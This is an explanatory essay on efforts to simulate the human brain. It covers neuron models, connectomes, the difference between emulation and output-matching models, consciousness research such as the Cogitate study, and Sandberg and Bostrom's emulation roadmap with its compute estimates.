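# Simulating the human brain on a computer: the routes proposed and why their dates are hard to forecast

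## What it means to simulate a brain

Brain simulation means running a model of all or part of a brain on a computer. Neuroscientists already do this for worms, flies and small pieces of mouse cortex, and some teams have run networks close to the human brain in size, though with very simplified neurons. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on copying whole brains, and probably no more than 5,000 including everyone in overlapping fields.

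Many people expect that once science understands consciousness and thought, a computer will be able to simulate the human brain "in silico", that is, in a chip instead of in living tissue. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, argued in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* that evolution and development follow rules when they build a brain. If researchers can work out those rules, he wrote, there is "no logical reason" why they could not apply them to build a brain on a computer. His approach requires less than the popular prediction does, because researchers would need the rules for building a brain but not a theory of thought.

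The prediction makes three claims: that neuroscience will explain thought and consciousness, that whoever has the explanation can then build the simulation, and that the finished simulation will think and perhaps feel. Informed people dispute each of them. Medical Xpress (2014) reported the doubts of Kathinka Evers and Yadin Dudai about the European Union's Human Brain Project: present knowledge is very limited, the data are hard to collect, and it is unclear whether we could understand what we had built. A writer in the New Statesman argues instead that we have to build the brain to see it start to work, and that an explanation of conscious experience may come at the end. On whether the result would think, National Geographic's *Will we ever simulate the brain* cites Eugene Izhikevich, who helped to build a model with 100 billion neurons. He is convinced that a network could match a real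 brain's anatomy so well that an expert slicing through it would not notice the difference. The article counters that this would be a simulation of a dead brain in a vat. A living brain has electrical activity, a body and surroundings, and nobody knows what would emerge if a computer reproduced those too.

### Neurons, synapses and the wiring between them

Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's signals. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a standard textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, divides a typical neuron into three parts. Branching dendrites collect signals from other neurons, the cell body (or soma) adds them up, and a long thin axon carries the output away. The output is a spike, an electrical pulse of about 100 millivolts (mV) that lasts one or two thousandths of a second. All the spikes of a given neuron look much alike, so the information is in their number and timing, not their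 shape.

A synapse is the junction where one neuron's axon meets another neuron's dendrite or soma. At the most common kind, an arriving spike causes the axon to release a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, into a tiny gap. Receptors on the far side detect it and open channels, which let charged particles flow in and slightly change the receiving neuron's voltage. An excitatory synapse pushes the voltage towards the level at which the neuron fires, and an inhibitory synapse pushes it away. The inside of a resting neuron is at about −65 mV relative to its surroundings. A single excitatory input raises this voltage by around 1 mV, but the neuron fires only after a rise of 20 to 30 mV. According to Gerstner and colleagues, about 20 to 50 spikes must therefore arrive within a short time to make the neuron fire once. A single neuron in the cortex often sends its output to more than 10,000 others.

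In the roundworm *C. elegans*, the smallest animal that brain modellers commonly study, only a few neurons seem to spike, and the motor neurons are thought to rely mainly on voltages that rise and fall smoothly.

Two further processes make a brain harder to model than a fixed circuit. One is plasticity, in which synapses grow stronger or weaker according to the spikes that have passed through them, and neurons grow new connections and prune old ones. The other is neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how neurons respond to their inputs. These chemicals can act on cells that share no synapse with the cell that released them. Even the worm has genes for more than 300 related signalling molecules called neuropeptides, small protein fragments whose effects last from seconds to hours.

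A connectome is a map of neurons and the synapses that connect them. Researchers make one by slicing a preserved brain very thinly, photographing the slices under an electron microscope and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. The first connectome, of the worm C. elegans, appeared in 1986 after some 15 years of work. A connectome reveals little about the receptors and channels that determine how strongly each connection acts, and it records the wiring at a single moment, although plasticity keeps changing it in a living brain.

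### One neuron, computed step by step

The simplest useful model of a neuron throws away its shape. Modellers call it a point neuron: it adds up its inputs at a single point and fires at a threshold. The best-known version is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which Naud and Gerstner trace back to Lapicque in 1907. It treats the cell membrane as a simple electrical circuit that stores charge and slowly leaks it. EPFL's *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a chapter from the online edition of the same textbook, derives this equation from that circuit:

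τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I

Here u is the voltage across the membrane, u_rest is its resting value, I is the incoming current and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets the speed of the leak. If the input stops, the voltage returns towards rest, closing about 63 percent of the remaining gap in every interval of length τ. An added rule handles spikes. When u reaches the threshold, the model records the time of a spike and sets u to a reset value, without simulating the spike's shape.

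Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied this kind of model to the whole brain of the fruit fly. They set both the resting and the reset voltage at −52 mV, the threshold at −45 mV and τ at 20 milliseconds (ms). After a spike, inputs have no effect on the neuron for 2.2 ms. A computer approximates the smooth curve of the voltage in small steps. Students at Neuromatch, which teaches computational neuroscience online, do this with the Euler method: they calculate how fast the voltage is changing now, assume that this rate holds for one step, update the voltage and repeat. With steps of 1 ms, the change in each step is the input minus the leak, divided by 20. Suppose the input R · I is a steady 40 mV.

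| Time | Voltage at start | Input minus leak | Change | Voltage at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 ms | −52.00 mV | 40 − 0 | +2.00 | −50.00 mV |
| 1–2 ms | −50.00 mV | 40 − 2.0 | +1.90 | −48.10 mV |
| 2–3 ms | −48.10 mV | 40 − 3.9 | +1.81 | −46.29 mV |
| 3–4 ms | −46.29 mV | 40 − 5.7 | +1.71 | −44.58 mV: spike |

The voltage passes −45 mV in the fourth step, and the neuron fires. The voltage then drops back to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 ms before rising again. This cycle produces about 160 spikes a second. With a steady input of 5 mV, the voltage rises slowly to −47 mV, where leak and input balance, so the neuron never fires.

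In the fly model, the input comes from other neurons. Each excitatory synapse that receives a spike adds 0.275 mV to the push, so a push of 40 mV corresponds to about 145 synapses acting at once. The push then fades with a time constant of 5 ms. A single volley through 145 synapses would therefore raise the voltage by only about 6.3 mV at its peak, just short of the 7 mV the neuron needs to fire. Two volleys in quick succession would make it fire, so even in this crude model the timing of the inputs matters.

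Shiu and colleagues' model of the fruit fly brain is crude. Every neuron has the same constants, so the neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. The model has no neuromodulators and no neurons that signal without spiking, and every cell stays silent until something stimulates it. It is also simple to run. *Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila* reused the model to stimulate chosen neurons for one simulated second, repeated each simulation 30 times and averaged the results.

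### From a worm to a human

The fly model repeats this sum for 127,400 neurons. The companion website to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) lists the animals that modellers have concentrated on. The last column below is simple division.

| Animal | Neurons (approx.) | Brain volume | Neurons compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | – |
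| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | 330 times |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | 1.4 times |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 500 times |
| Human | 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | 1,200 times |

Even an excellent working model of a fly's brain would have only about one neuron for every 600,000 in a human brain. Neuron counts also understate the gap, because the fly has a few hundred synapses per neuron, around 50 million in total, whereas a neuron in the human cortex has thousands. Zanichelli and colleagues give no total for human synapses.

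The figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less firm than its constant repetition suggests. It comes from a count by Azevedo and colleagues. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* gives their result as 86.1 billion, plus or minus 8.1 billion, from the brains of four men aged between 50 and 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the number and that estimates run from 61 to 99 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends both the figure and the counting method. The dispute matters to anatomists but makes little difference to forecasters, because a 30 percent error is small beside the 1,200-fold gap between mouse and human.

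### Copying the causes or copying the outputs

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, because a diary contains far less information than the writer's brain. A faithful copy of the brain's workings would either find the memory or report that there was none.

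A copy of that second sort is an emulation. It reproduces the brain's internal causes of activity, at some chosen level of detail, and so gets the outputs right. The diary model is an output-matching model, which gives the same outputs for the same inputs by whatever internal means work. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a framework that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008, use "simulation" only for output-matching models, in contrast to "emulation". Most people use "simulation" for any brain model running on a computer, including emulations, and that broader sense is more convenient.

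A model that matches the brain's outputs may be all that an engineer wants. Using it to predict what the brain would do in an unrecorded situation is risky, because the model has only been shown to match the recordings.

Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" as one that includes approximately all of the brain's neurons, follows an accurate map of its synapses, represents different types of cell, uses at least point neurons, and runs at the timescale of spikes. The fly model does well on most of these criteria but poorly on cell types. An emulation that meets them all may still not be a good one, because how closely its predictions match a living brain is measured separately. The threshold for a "whole brain" is a matter of convention. Their report sets it at 90 percent of the neurons, and its companion website sets it at 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of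 the brain's volume.

### Thought and consciousness

The popular prediction covers both thought and consciousness, which are different things and require different evidence. Thought here means the ability to remember, reason, plan and answer unfamiliar questions, which an outsider can test. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, for example if it feels pain rather than merely behaving like a creature in pain. The philosopher David Chalmers called the scientific explanation of conscious experience "the hard problem", and no test of behaviour obviously settles whether a system is conscious.

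A simulation might therefore satisfy half of the prediction, since an output-matching model could reason well while giving nobody a reason to think that it felt anything. The question is harder for an emulation, because it shares the brain's causal organisation at some level and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for consciousness. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that consciousness depends on whether a machine's own physical processes have the relevant organisation, not merely on whether somebody can describe it as running the right computation. On this view, the machine need not duplicate a biological brain. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report, which is reasonable in a technical document, but a project could meet all their criteria without settling whether the result felt anything.

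### What a forecast of a date says

The public usually hears predictions about brain simulation as a single year. A careful forecast spreads probability over many years, and the single year is most often its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. For example, a forecaster might give a 10 percent chance that a human brain emulation will exist within 20 years, 50 percent within 60 years and 90 percent within 200. Her median is 60 years. Her 80 percent interval, which leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, runs from 20 to 200 years. Reporting only that she "expects it in 60 years" leaves out most of what she believes, including how unsure she is.

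An interval also makes a forecaster easier to check. If she makes many forecasts and her 80 percent intervals are well calibrated, about eight in ten of the events should fall inside them. If only four in ten do, she was overconfident, even if her medians looked sensible.

Some forecasters think the event may never happen, and headlines tend to miss how this affects the median. Someone who puts the chance of "never" at 60 percent has no median date. Surveys sometimes get around this by asking for a date on the assumption that the event does happen. This is a different question, and the answers are much earlier and more definite. If five experts give medians of 20, 30, 60 and 200 years and "never", the group's median is 60 years, which does not show that they disagree about whether the event is possible.

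Some people think science must explain the brain before anyone can simulate it. Others think engineers can copy a brain without explaining it, or that models trained on data will make both explaining and copying unnecessary. Still others think no simulation would have a mind, however well it worked. The choice between these views, and any date attached to it, depends on four disputed points: whether a wiring diagram is enough; how much data, money and computing a simulation of a human brain would need; how earlier predictions turned out; and whether anyone can predict when a scientific discovery will happen.

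## The view that the brain must be explained first

When the European Commission funded Henry Markram's Human Brain Project in 2013, many neuroscientists objected. According to National Geographic, their common complaint was that the brain is too complicated to simulate and not yet understood well enough. The complaint reflects the view that scientists should explain the brain before simulating it. Defenders of this view can argue that engineers could use an explanation to decide what to leave out, and that without one nobody could tell whether a simulation was working properly.

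### Knowing what to leave out

Much of the brain's enormous detail may have nothing to do with thinking. Neurons have to feed and repair themselves, for example, which simulated neurons do not need to do. But nobody knows how much detail a simulation can leave out. Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* quotes a psychologist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who doubts that anyone can yet say whether simulating the brain down to its molecules would be enough. The psychologist adds that knowing how the brain computes might provide a shortcut, because researchers could then simulate only the essential parts.

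The usual comparison is with aircraft, which engineers who understood lift could build without feathers or flapping wings. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* applies the comparison to language models, which can finish a sentence as a person would, though their architecture differs from the brain's.

David Marr and Tomaso Poggio gave the idea its standard form in 1982, when they separated three levels of understanding an information-processing system. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) summarises them. The computational level covers the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level covers the procedure it follows and how it represents information. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure, which in a brain include ion channels, synapses and wiring.

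Simple addition illustrates the difference between the levels. Suppose a machine is given 5 and 3 and returns 8. At the computational level, "it adds" is a complete description. One procedure for adding works in binary, where 5 is 101 and 3 is 011. Working from the right, 1 and 1 give 0 and carry 1; 0, 1 and the carried 1 give 0 and carry 1; and 1, 0 and the carried 1 give 0 and carry 1. The last carried 1 becomes the leading digit, so the result is 1000, which is 8. A different procedure starts at 5 and counts up three times. Both give the same answers, but counting takes longer when the second number is larger, so an observer could tell the machines apart by timing them, without opening them. Either procedure could be implemented with transistors, cogwheels or a clerk using a pencil.

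Someone who knew only what the brain computes could build a model that matches its outputs. If they also knew the procedure the brain uses, they could build a machine that follows the same steps, in any convenient material. That machine would be a coarse emulation, because it would reproduce the procedure but not the cells.

The closest practical example of this route is Spaun, a model that the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith presented in 2012. It has only 2.5 million neurons, but he arranged them according to what neuroscientists know about the brain's architecture. According to National Geographic, Spaun can recognise and copy lists of numbers, do simple arithmetic and solve basic reasoning problems. Like people, it remembers the items at the start and end of a list best. This is better evidence that Spaun works like the brain than correct answers would be, because shared mistakes suggest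 a shared procedure. IBM's SyNAPSE simulation, presented in the same month, had 530 billion neurons, over 200,000 times as many, but performed no particular task until somebody programmed it. Still, Spaun's success at a handful of tasks is weak evidence that its design would extend to the rest of human thought.

Many people want a brain simulation to reproduce a particular person, and even a complete theory of the brain would not be enough for that. A theory of memory would explain how people remember but would not contain any one person's memories, so engineers would still need data from that person's brain.

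A deeper worry is that the levels may not be so easy to separate in a brain. Engineers design chips so that a programmer can ignore the transistors, whereas brains evolved without any pressure to be easy to describe. Jonas and Kording argue that if the brain is simple, a person can guess a model of it, test the guess and eventually arrive at the right one, but if it is not, this process may never converge. Nobody knows whether the brain is simple in this sense, and the case for explaining it first depends heavily on the answer.

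### Checking a simulation that nobody understands

Suppose a team switches on a detailed simulation of a human brain and every neuron fires at once. The simulation has a wrong constant, a missing chemical or a badly traced connection somewhere. To find a fault like this, a programmer compares each part of a program with a specification of what it should do, but for a brain, only a theory of the brain could supply that specification.

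National Geographic points out that even if a simulation built up from cells showed intelligence, its builders would struggle to say where the intelligence came from, because a very good simulation of a brain is as complicated as a brain. By contrast, users of Eliasmith's model, Spaun, can disable one region and check whether the model's abilities suffer as they expected.

Markram replied that what his model did was secondary. "We're trying to organise the data," he told the magazine, and he argued that a unified model would show researchers which gaps to fill next. That is a sensible aim for a research tool, but achieving it would fall far short of building a computer that thinks.

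A better reply to the debugging argument is that builders can check a simulation against a living brain instead of a theory. They can compare recordings, or run a perturbation test, in which they switch the same neurons on or off in an animal and in the model and compare the results. A mismatch would show that something was wrong even if they had no idea how the brain worked, though it would not always show where. Nobody can record or stimulate a human brain this thoroughly, however. The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion, that a theory would make checking much easier but is not essential.

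### What counts as understanding

People who say that science must understand the brain first can mean at least four things, some much more demanding than others.

Prediction is the least demanding standard of understanding. According to Medical Xpress's account of Evers and Dudai's paper, many scientists take understanding a system to mean having a mental model that predicts how it would behave under different conditions. In 2014 neuroscientists could make such predictions for only a limited number of basic brain functions.

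Control also requires knowing what to change to get a chosen result. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed a test of this kind in 2002, when he asked whether biologists could fix a broken radio. But control does not require much theory, since anaesthetists switch consciousness off and on every day without an agreed account of what it is.

A compressed theory lets us derive a system's behaviour from a description far shorter than a full account of its parts. Engineers have one for a computer processor, and it covers thousands of transistors without mentioning any of them. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, operates on numbers held in small stores called registers, and saves the result.

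The most demanding standard for understanding a brain region is the ability to build a replacement for it. Jonas and Kording explain that researchers meet this standard when they can describe the region's inputs, outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough for an artificial part to replace it. Some engineers are attempting this for parts of the sensory and memory systems.

A perfect simulation would give its owners prediction and control immediately, even if they had no theory. They could run it forward to see what happened, or damage it and try out repairs. Anyone who insists on understanding before simulation must therefore mean a compressed theory or the ability to rebuild the brain from one, because prediction and control could come afterwards.

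### Neuroscience tried out on a computer chip

To test whether more data would produce such a theory, Jonas and Kording used a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor, which powered the Apple I. An earlier team, Visual6502, had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors. This map was in effect a connectome, and a simulation based on it was accurate enough to run classic video games.

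Jonas and Kording treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours of an animal. They counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike, then applied the methods that neuroscientists use on brains, with access to every component at every moment.

| Method | Finding on the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types | The chip has one physical type |
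| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,560 stop all three games; 186 stop only one | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Match activity to the screen | A few transistors respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Average the activity in each area | Rhythms that resemble those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products |
| Ask whether past activity in one area helps to predict another | Some true links, such as registers to accumulator (the store for results) | The accumulator also affects the registers, a link the method missed in Pitfall |
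| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its read–write signal | Both signals are real, but they do not explain how the chip computes |

In the experiment with disabled transistors, a researcher could easily mistake a transistor that Donkey Kong needs for one dedicated to that game. The transistors perform simple operations such as addition, and a given game may or may not depend on a particular one when it starts up. Several of the methods found real features of the processor, but none led to the short description of fetching, decoding and storing that electrical engineering students learn.

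Jonas and Kording accept the objection that a brain is not a processor, and warn against generalising too freely. Neurons are analogue, work in parallel on a huge scale and have far more inputs than transistors do. But many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, since it has only a few thousand parts, all of one type, and behaves the same way every time.

Their narrow choice of behaviour is a more serious weakness. They simulated only the start-up of three games. They concede that disabling transistors would have told them much more if they had made the chip repeat a single sum. Neuroscientists do try to design tasks that isolate one function, although this is extremely difficult in a brain. The study is good evidence that unlimited data is not enough when researchers analyse it with the standard methods of 2017, but not that better methods would fail.

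Jonas and Kording's paper also contains evidence against the view that explanation must come first. The chip's simulation ran perfectly from a wiring diagram and exact knowledge of how one transistor turns inputs into outputs, without any account of what the registers were for. Some engineering knowledge did help, because the Visual6502 team inferred another 1,018 transistors that their photographs could not capture. But the main requirement was to understand the parts, and Jonas and Kording note that researchers have no technique for recovering the equivalent input–output rule for every neuron in a connectome.

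### Where the explanation of consciousness stands

The popular prediction also requires an explanation of consciousness, but there are too many candidate theories. Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories based in the biology of the brain. Robert Kuhn, using a looser definition, counted more than 200 in 2024.

Two theories of consciousness have attracted particular attention. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain amplifies that information and broadcasts it across a wide network, in which the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain is especially important. Proponents call the sudden amplification "ignition". According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's intrinsic ability to influence itself. A quantity called phi measures how much of the network's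 information cannot be reduced to that of its parts. Proponents expect phi to be highest towards the back of the cortex.

The theories are meant to explain somewhat different things. *Illuminating consciousness* points out that integrated information theory addresses why a physical system should have experience at all. Workspace theory mainly explains how information becomes available for a person to report, and explains less about why this should feel like anything.

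The Cogitate consortium tested the two theories against each other and published the results in Nature as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). In this adversarial collaboration, proponents of both theories and neutral researchers agreed beforehand on the experiment, the predictions and what would count as failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

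The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes while watching for rare targets. Each image appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, facing left, right or forwards. The researchers recorded brain activity in 120 people with scanners that track blood flow, and in 102 with magnetic sensors outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone could see the images clearly, so neither side could blame a failed prediction on a faint stimulus.

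One prediction concerned where the brain holds the content of an experience. The researchers trained software to work out from brain activity what a person was looking at. Using electrode data from the back of the cortex, it told faces from objects more than 95 percent of the time. Using data from the prefrontal cortex, it was right about 70 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance, which was consistent with workspace theory. But it could not tell from the prefrontal electrodes which way a face was pointing, although the participants could see this. With magnetic recordings it was right 35 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance, and even that small difference may have come from signals leaking from other regions. If the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, the direction of the face should have been detectable there.

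Another prediction concerned how the brain keeps an experience going. Proponents of integrated information theory expected activity at the back of the cortex to last as long as the image. Activity lasted that long at 25 of 657 electrodes, enough to pass the agreed test, though information about a face's direction faded after half a second even when the face stayed on the screen. Proponents of workspace theory expected a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and another when it vanished. The most serious failure for workspace theory was that none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern in the planned analysis. The same analysis found the pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it.

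The last prediction concerned which regions synchronise their activity. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchrony between early visual areas and the areas that respond to faces or objects. The researchers found only brief synchrony, and at the wrong frequencies, which was the theory's most serious failure. However, this result is based on limited data, since one of the analyses had 12 electrodes in early visual cortex and 472 in prefrontal cortex. Workspace theory predicted a brief link between the prefrontal cortex and the face or object areas. The agreed measure did not show this link in the electrode data, but a different, exploratory measure did.

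The consortium declined to name a winner, and neither camp gave up. Christof Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory who had already lost a 25-year bet with David Chalmers about finding the seat of consciousness, told GeekWire that his side was working on ways to explain the failed synchrony prediction. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen this kind of response. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core and a proposal about where in the brain that core operates. Only the proposal is easy to test, so theorists can revise it after a failed prediction and keep the core.

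Critics of the field disagree about what went wrong. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that the neuroscientists Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale consider such theories too vague and flexible to fail decisively. Owen's best-known result did not depend on any of them. His team asked a patient in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and her brain responded as healthy volunteers' brains did. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, blame the measurements instead. Rival theories often make predictions about the same quantities, so a failed prediction can count against several theories without distinguishing between them. The two complaints are compatible, and the Cogitate results fit both.

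Cogitate is part of a larger programme of adversarial tests, and was the only project in it with published results when *Methodological issues in consciousness research* appeared in 2025. Other teams have since published their plans. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), who were still collecting data, describe in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* a test of the idea that what a person sees changes only when they actively look or attend. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a test of whether differences in the brain's connections distort perceived space even where there is no neural activity, as integrated information theory implies. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, extend the Cogitate contest to monkeys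 and mice, where single neurons are easier to record.

Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both worked on the Cogitate study, argue in The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) that the science of consciousness has stalled, and that the cause may be the common assumption that waking experience is a continuous stream. If scientists are still debating whether experience is continuous, they are not close to an explanation that engineers could build from.

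### Building in order to understand

The main reply is that building brains on computers is how neuroscientists will come to understand them. Asimov Press makes this argument in an essay that quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." The essay suggests that, since nobody knows how the firing of neurons relates to personality or consciousness, brain models could help researchers test hypotheses quickly.

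Feynman's sentence implies that anyone who understands a thing can create it. This does not quite support the view that the brain must be explained first, because people can create things without understanding them. Parents are an obvious example, as are the developers of artificial neural networks, which Jonas and Kording described in 2017 as still largely opaque to their makers.

A better argument for building first is that a working simulation would be an ideal experimental subject. Researchers could record every neuron, undo any damage and replay the same second with one thing changed. Jonas and Kording had these advantages with their chip, and the standard methods still failed, so access alone is clearly not enough. But one remedy they propose is to run experiments that isolate a single computation, and a simulation would make those much easier. Building first is a reasonable strategy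 if engineers can build a faithful simulation without a theory, but this argument doesn't show that they can.

### When a theory would be good enough to build from

A theory worth building from would separate the brain's essential features from its dispensable ones, and researchers could test that division directly. They would remove a feature the theory treats as dispensable and check that the model still behaved the same way. Then they would disturb an essential feature, in the model and in an animal, and check that both failed in the way the theory implied. They would need to write down their predictions first, as in the Cogitate study.

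A harder test would be to replace part of a living circuit with an artificial part designed from the theory, and see whether the animal behaved as before. According to the Georgia Tech psychologist, scientists cannot yet do this with even one neuron. Jonas and Kording suggest first trying the method on a processor, which is easier. There is little reason to trust the method's results on a brain if it cannot identify the adders in a chip.

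Passing tests like these would be enough for a theory of thought, but a theory of consciousness would also have to predict what people report experiencing in cases where its rivals predict something different. Its supporters would also have to find a way to test its core, because that is the part an engineer would use. Someone building a workspace in software needs to know what counts as broadcasting, and discovering where ignition happens in the human cortex would not settle that.

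## The view that a brain can be copied without being explained

A computer can run games written for the MOS 6502 chip by simulating the chip from a map of its transistors and a rule for how each one behaves. Supporters of whole brain emulation hope to do the same with neurons by scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model of its parts, and running the model. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked out this plan in detail in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a 2007 workshop in Oxford where specialists in neuroscience, scanning, computing and nanotechnology discussed what it would take. They described their report as a roadmap and a first draft.

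The view still has serious supporters. In *How far are we from human brain simulation*, an article for the Allen Institute, Muir (2026) suggests that researchers may reproduce the workings of a small animal's brain within several years, and that people alive today might see a human brain emulated.

### Why the parts might be enough

Sandberg and Bostrom's central argument, under the heading "Little need for whole-system understanding", is that to copy a brain, engineers need a database of its low-level parts and the "local update rules" by which those parts change from moment to moment. Engineers must know how a piece of cortex responds to signals, but not what its organisation is for. They could copy the brain without knowing how its parts produce consciousness or intelligence.

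Shores (2011), a critic of the plan, illustrates the principle in *Misbehaving Machines* with a swarm of gnats. Each gnat seems to fly at random, yet the swarm moves smoothly. A programmer who learned how one gnat reacts to its neighbours could simulate thousands of them, and the swarm's motion should appear without anyone having programmed it. Sandberg and Bostrom give an example from the brain. Synchronised rhythms may help to bind separate features into a single concept. If these rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their networks, a correct simulation of the neurons will produce the rhythms even if its builders have never heard of them.

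Sandberg and Bostrom also define an emulation mathematically. Suppose a system has an internal state x and receives an input I at each step. One function, f, fixes its next state, and another, g, fixes its output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

An output-matching model produces the same output O, within some tolerance, for the same inputs and starting state. An emulation must also have the same f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

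A lamp with a button shows the difference. The original device counts presses from 0 to 3, then starts again, and its lamp is on whenever the count is odd. A simpler device, with a single switch that flips at every press, turns its lamp on and off at exactly the same times. But it has only two states, while the original has four, so it is not an emulation. If somebody rewired both lamps to light on every fourth press, the simpler device would fail because it doesn't count presses.

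This definition is hard for a brain model to satisfy exactly because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model's behaviour would then be practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done.

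The plan also assumes that a computer can calculate whatever a brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom base this assumption on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, can compute any function that a physical system can. They point out that emulation would then be possible in principle, but perhaps not on any real computer.

### Scale separation

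"Low-level information" could mean anything down to the position of every atom. The plan is practical only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that engineers can predict its behaviour at one level without tracking the levels below.

Some systems can clearly be simulated at one level without simulating the finer detail below it. Physicists can simulate how a laser beam grows and decays without following the atoms that produce the light. An emulator for an old computer reproduces what the machine does with its stored bits without simulating the electric currents. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small eddies keep influencing large ones, so predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the small scale too.

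Nobody knows which kind of system the brain is. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances do sometimes grow. But even if single neurons matter, the individual molecules inside them may not. Modellers might be able to replace a synapse's detailed chemistry with a simple model of its effects, or track a chemical's concentration instead of its separate molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom think it less likely that modellers could replace whole columns of neurons with single units.

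People think coherently even though molecules in the brain jostle at random and synapses are unreliable. If thought depended on the exact position of each molecule, this jostling would presumably disrupt it. It is therefore plausible that a simulation can leave out detail below some cut-off coarser than single molecules, but that cut-off may still be too fine to be practical. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if there is no suitable cut-off.

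### Levels of detail and what they cost to run

At the workshop, John Fiala introduced a list of levels at which a modeller might work, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it. From level 4 onwards, each level adds detail to the one before. The last column gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of how many floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with decimals) a computer would have to perform each second to run a human brain.

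| Level | What the model tracks | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Abstract information processing, as in classic AI | No estimate |
| 2. Brain regions | Connections between functional areas | No estimate |
| 3. Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's firing and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron, and modulation | 10²² |
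| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes | 10²⁶ |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of those complexes | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell they are | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position of each molecule | 10⁴³ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate |

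The fruit fly model built from point neurons belongs roughly at level 4. Level 5 uses compartment models, which divide a neuron into many short pieces and calculate the voltage in each. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ compartments in a human brain, 1,000 operations per compartment at each step, and 10,000 steps a second, which gives 10²² operations a second. For level 4 they assumed 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per connection at each step, and 1,000 steps a second, which gives 10¹⁹, ten times the figure they printed. They call all these estimates debatable, and reckon that a tenfold error would move a forecast by only about five years if computers kept improving at the usual rate.

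As modellers move down the list, they need more computing power but less understanding of how the brain works. This is because basic mechanics is well understood, while nobody can say precisely what a region of cortex computes. A modeller with enough computing power to simulate every molecule would need almost no neuroscience.

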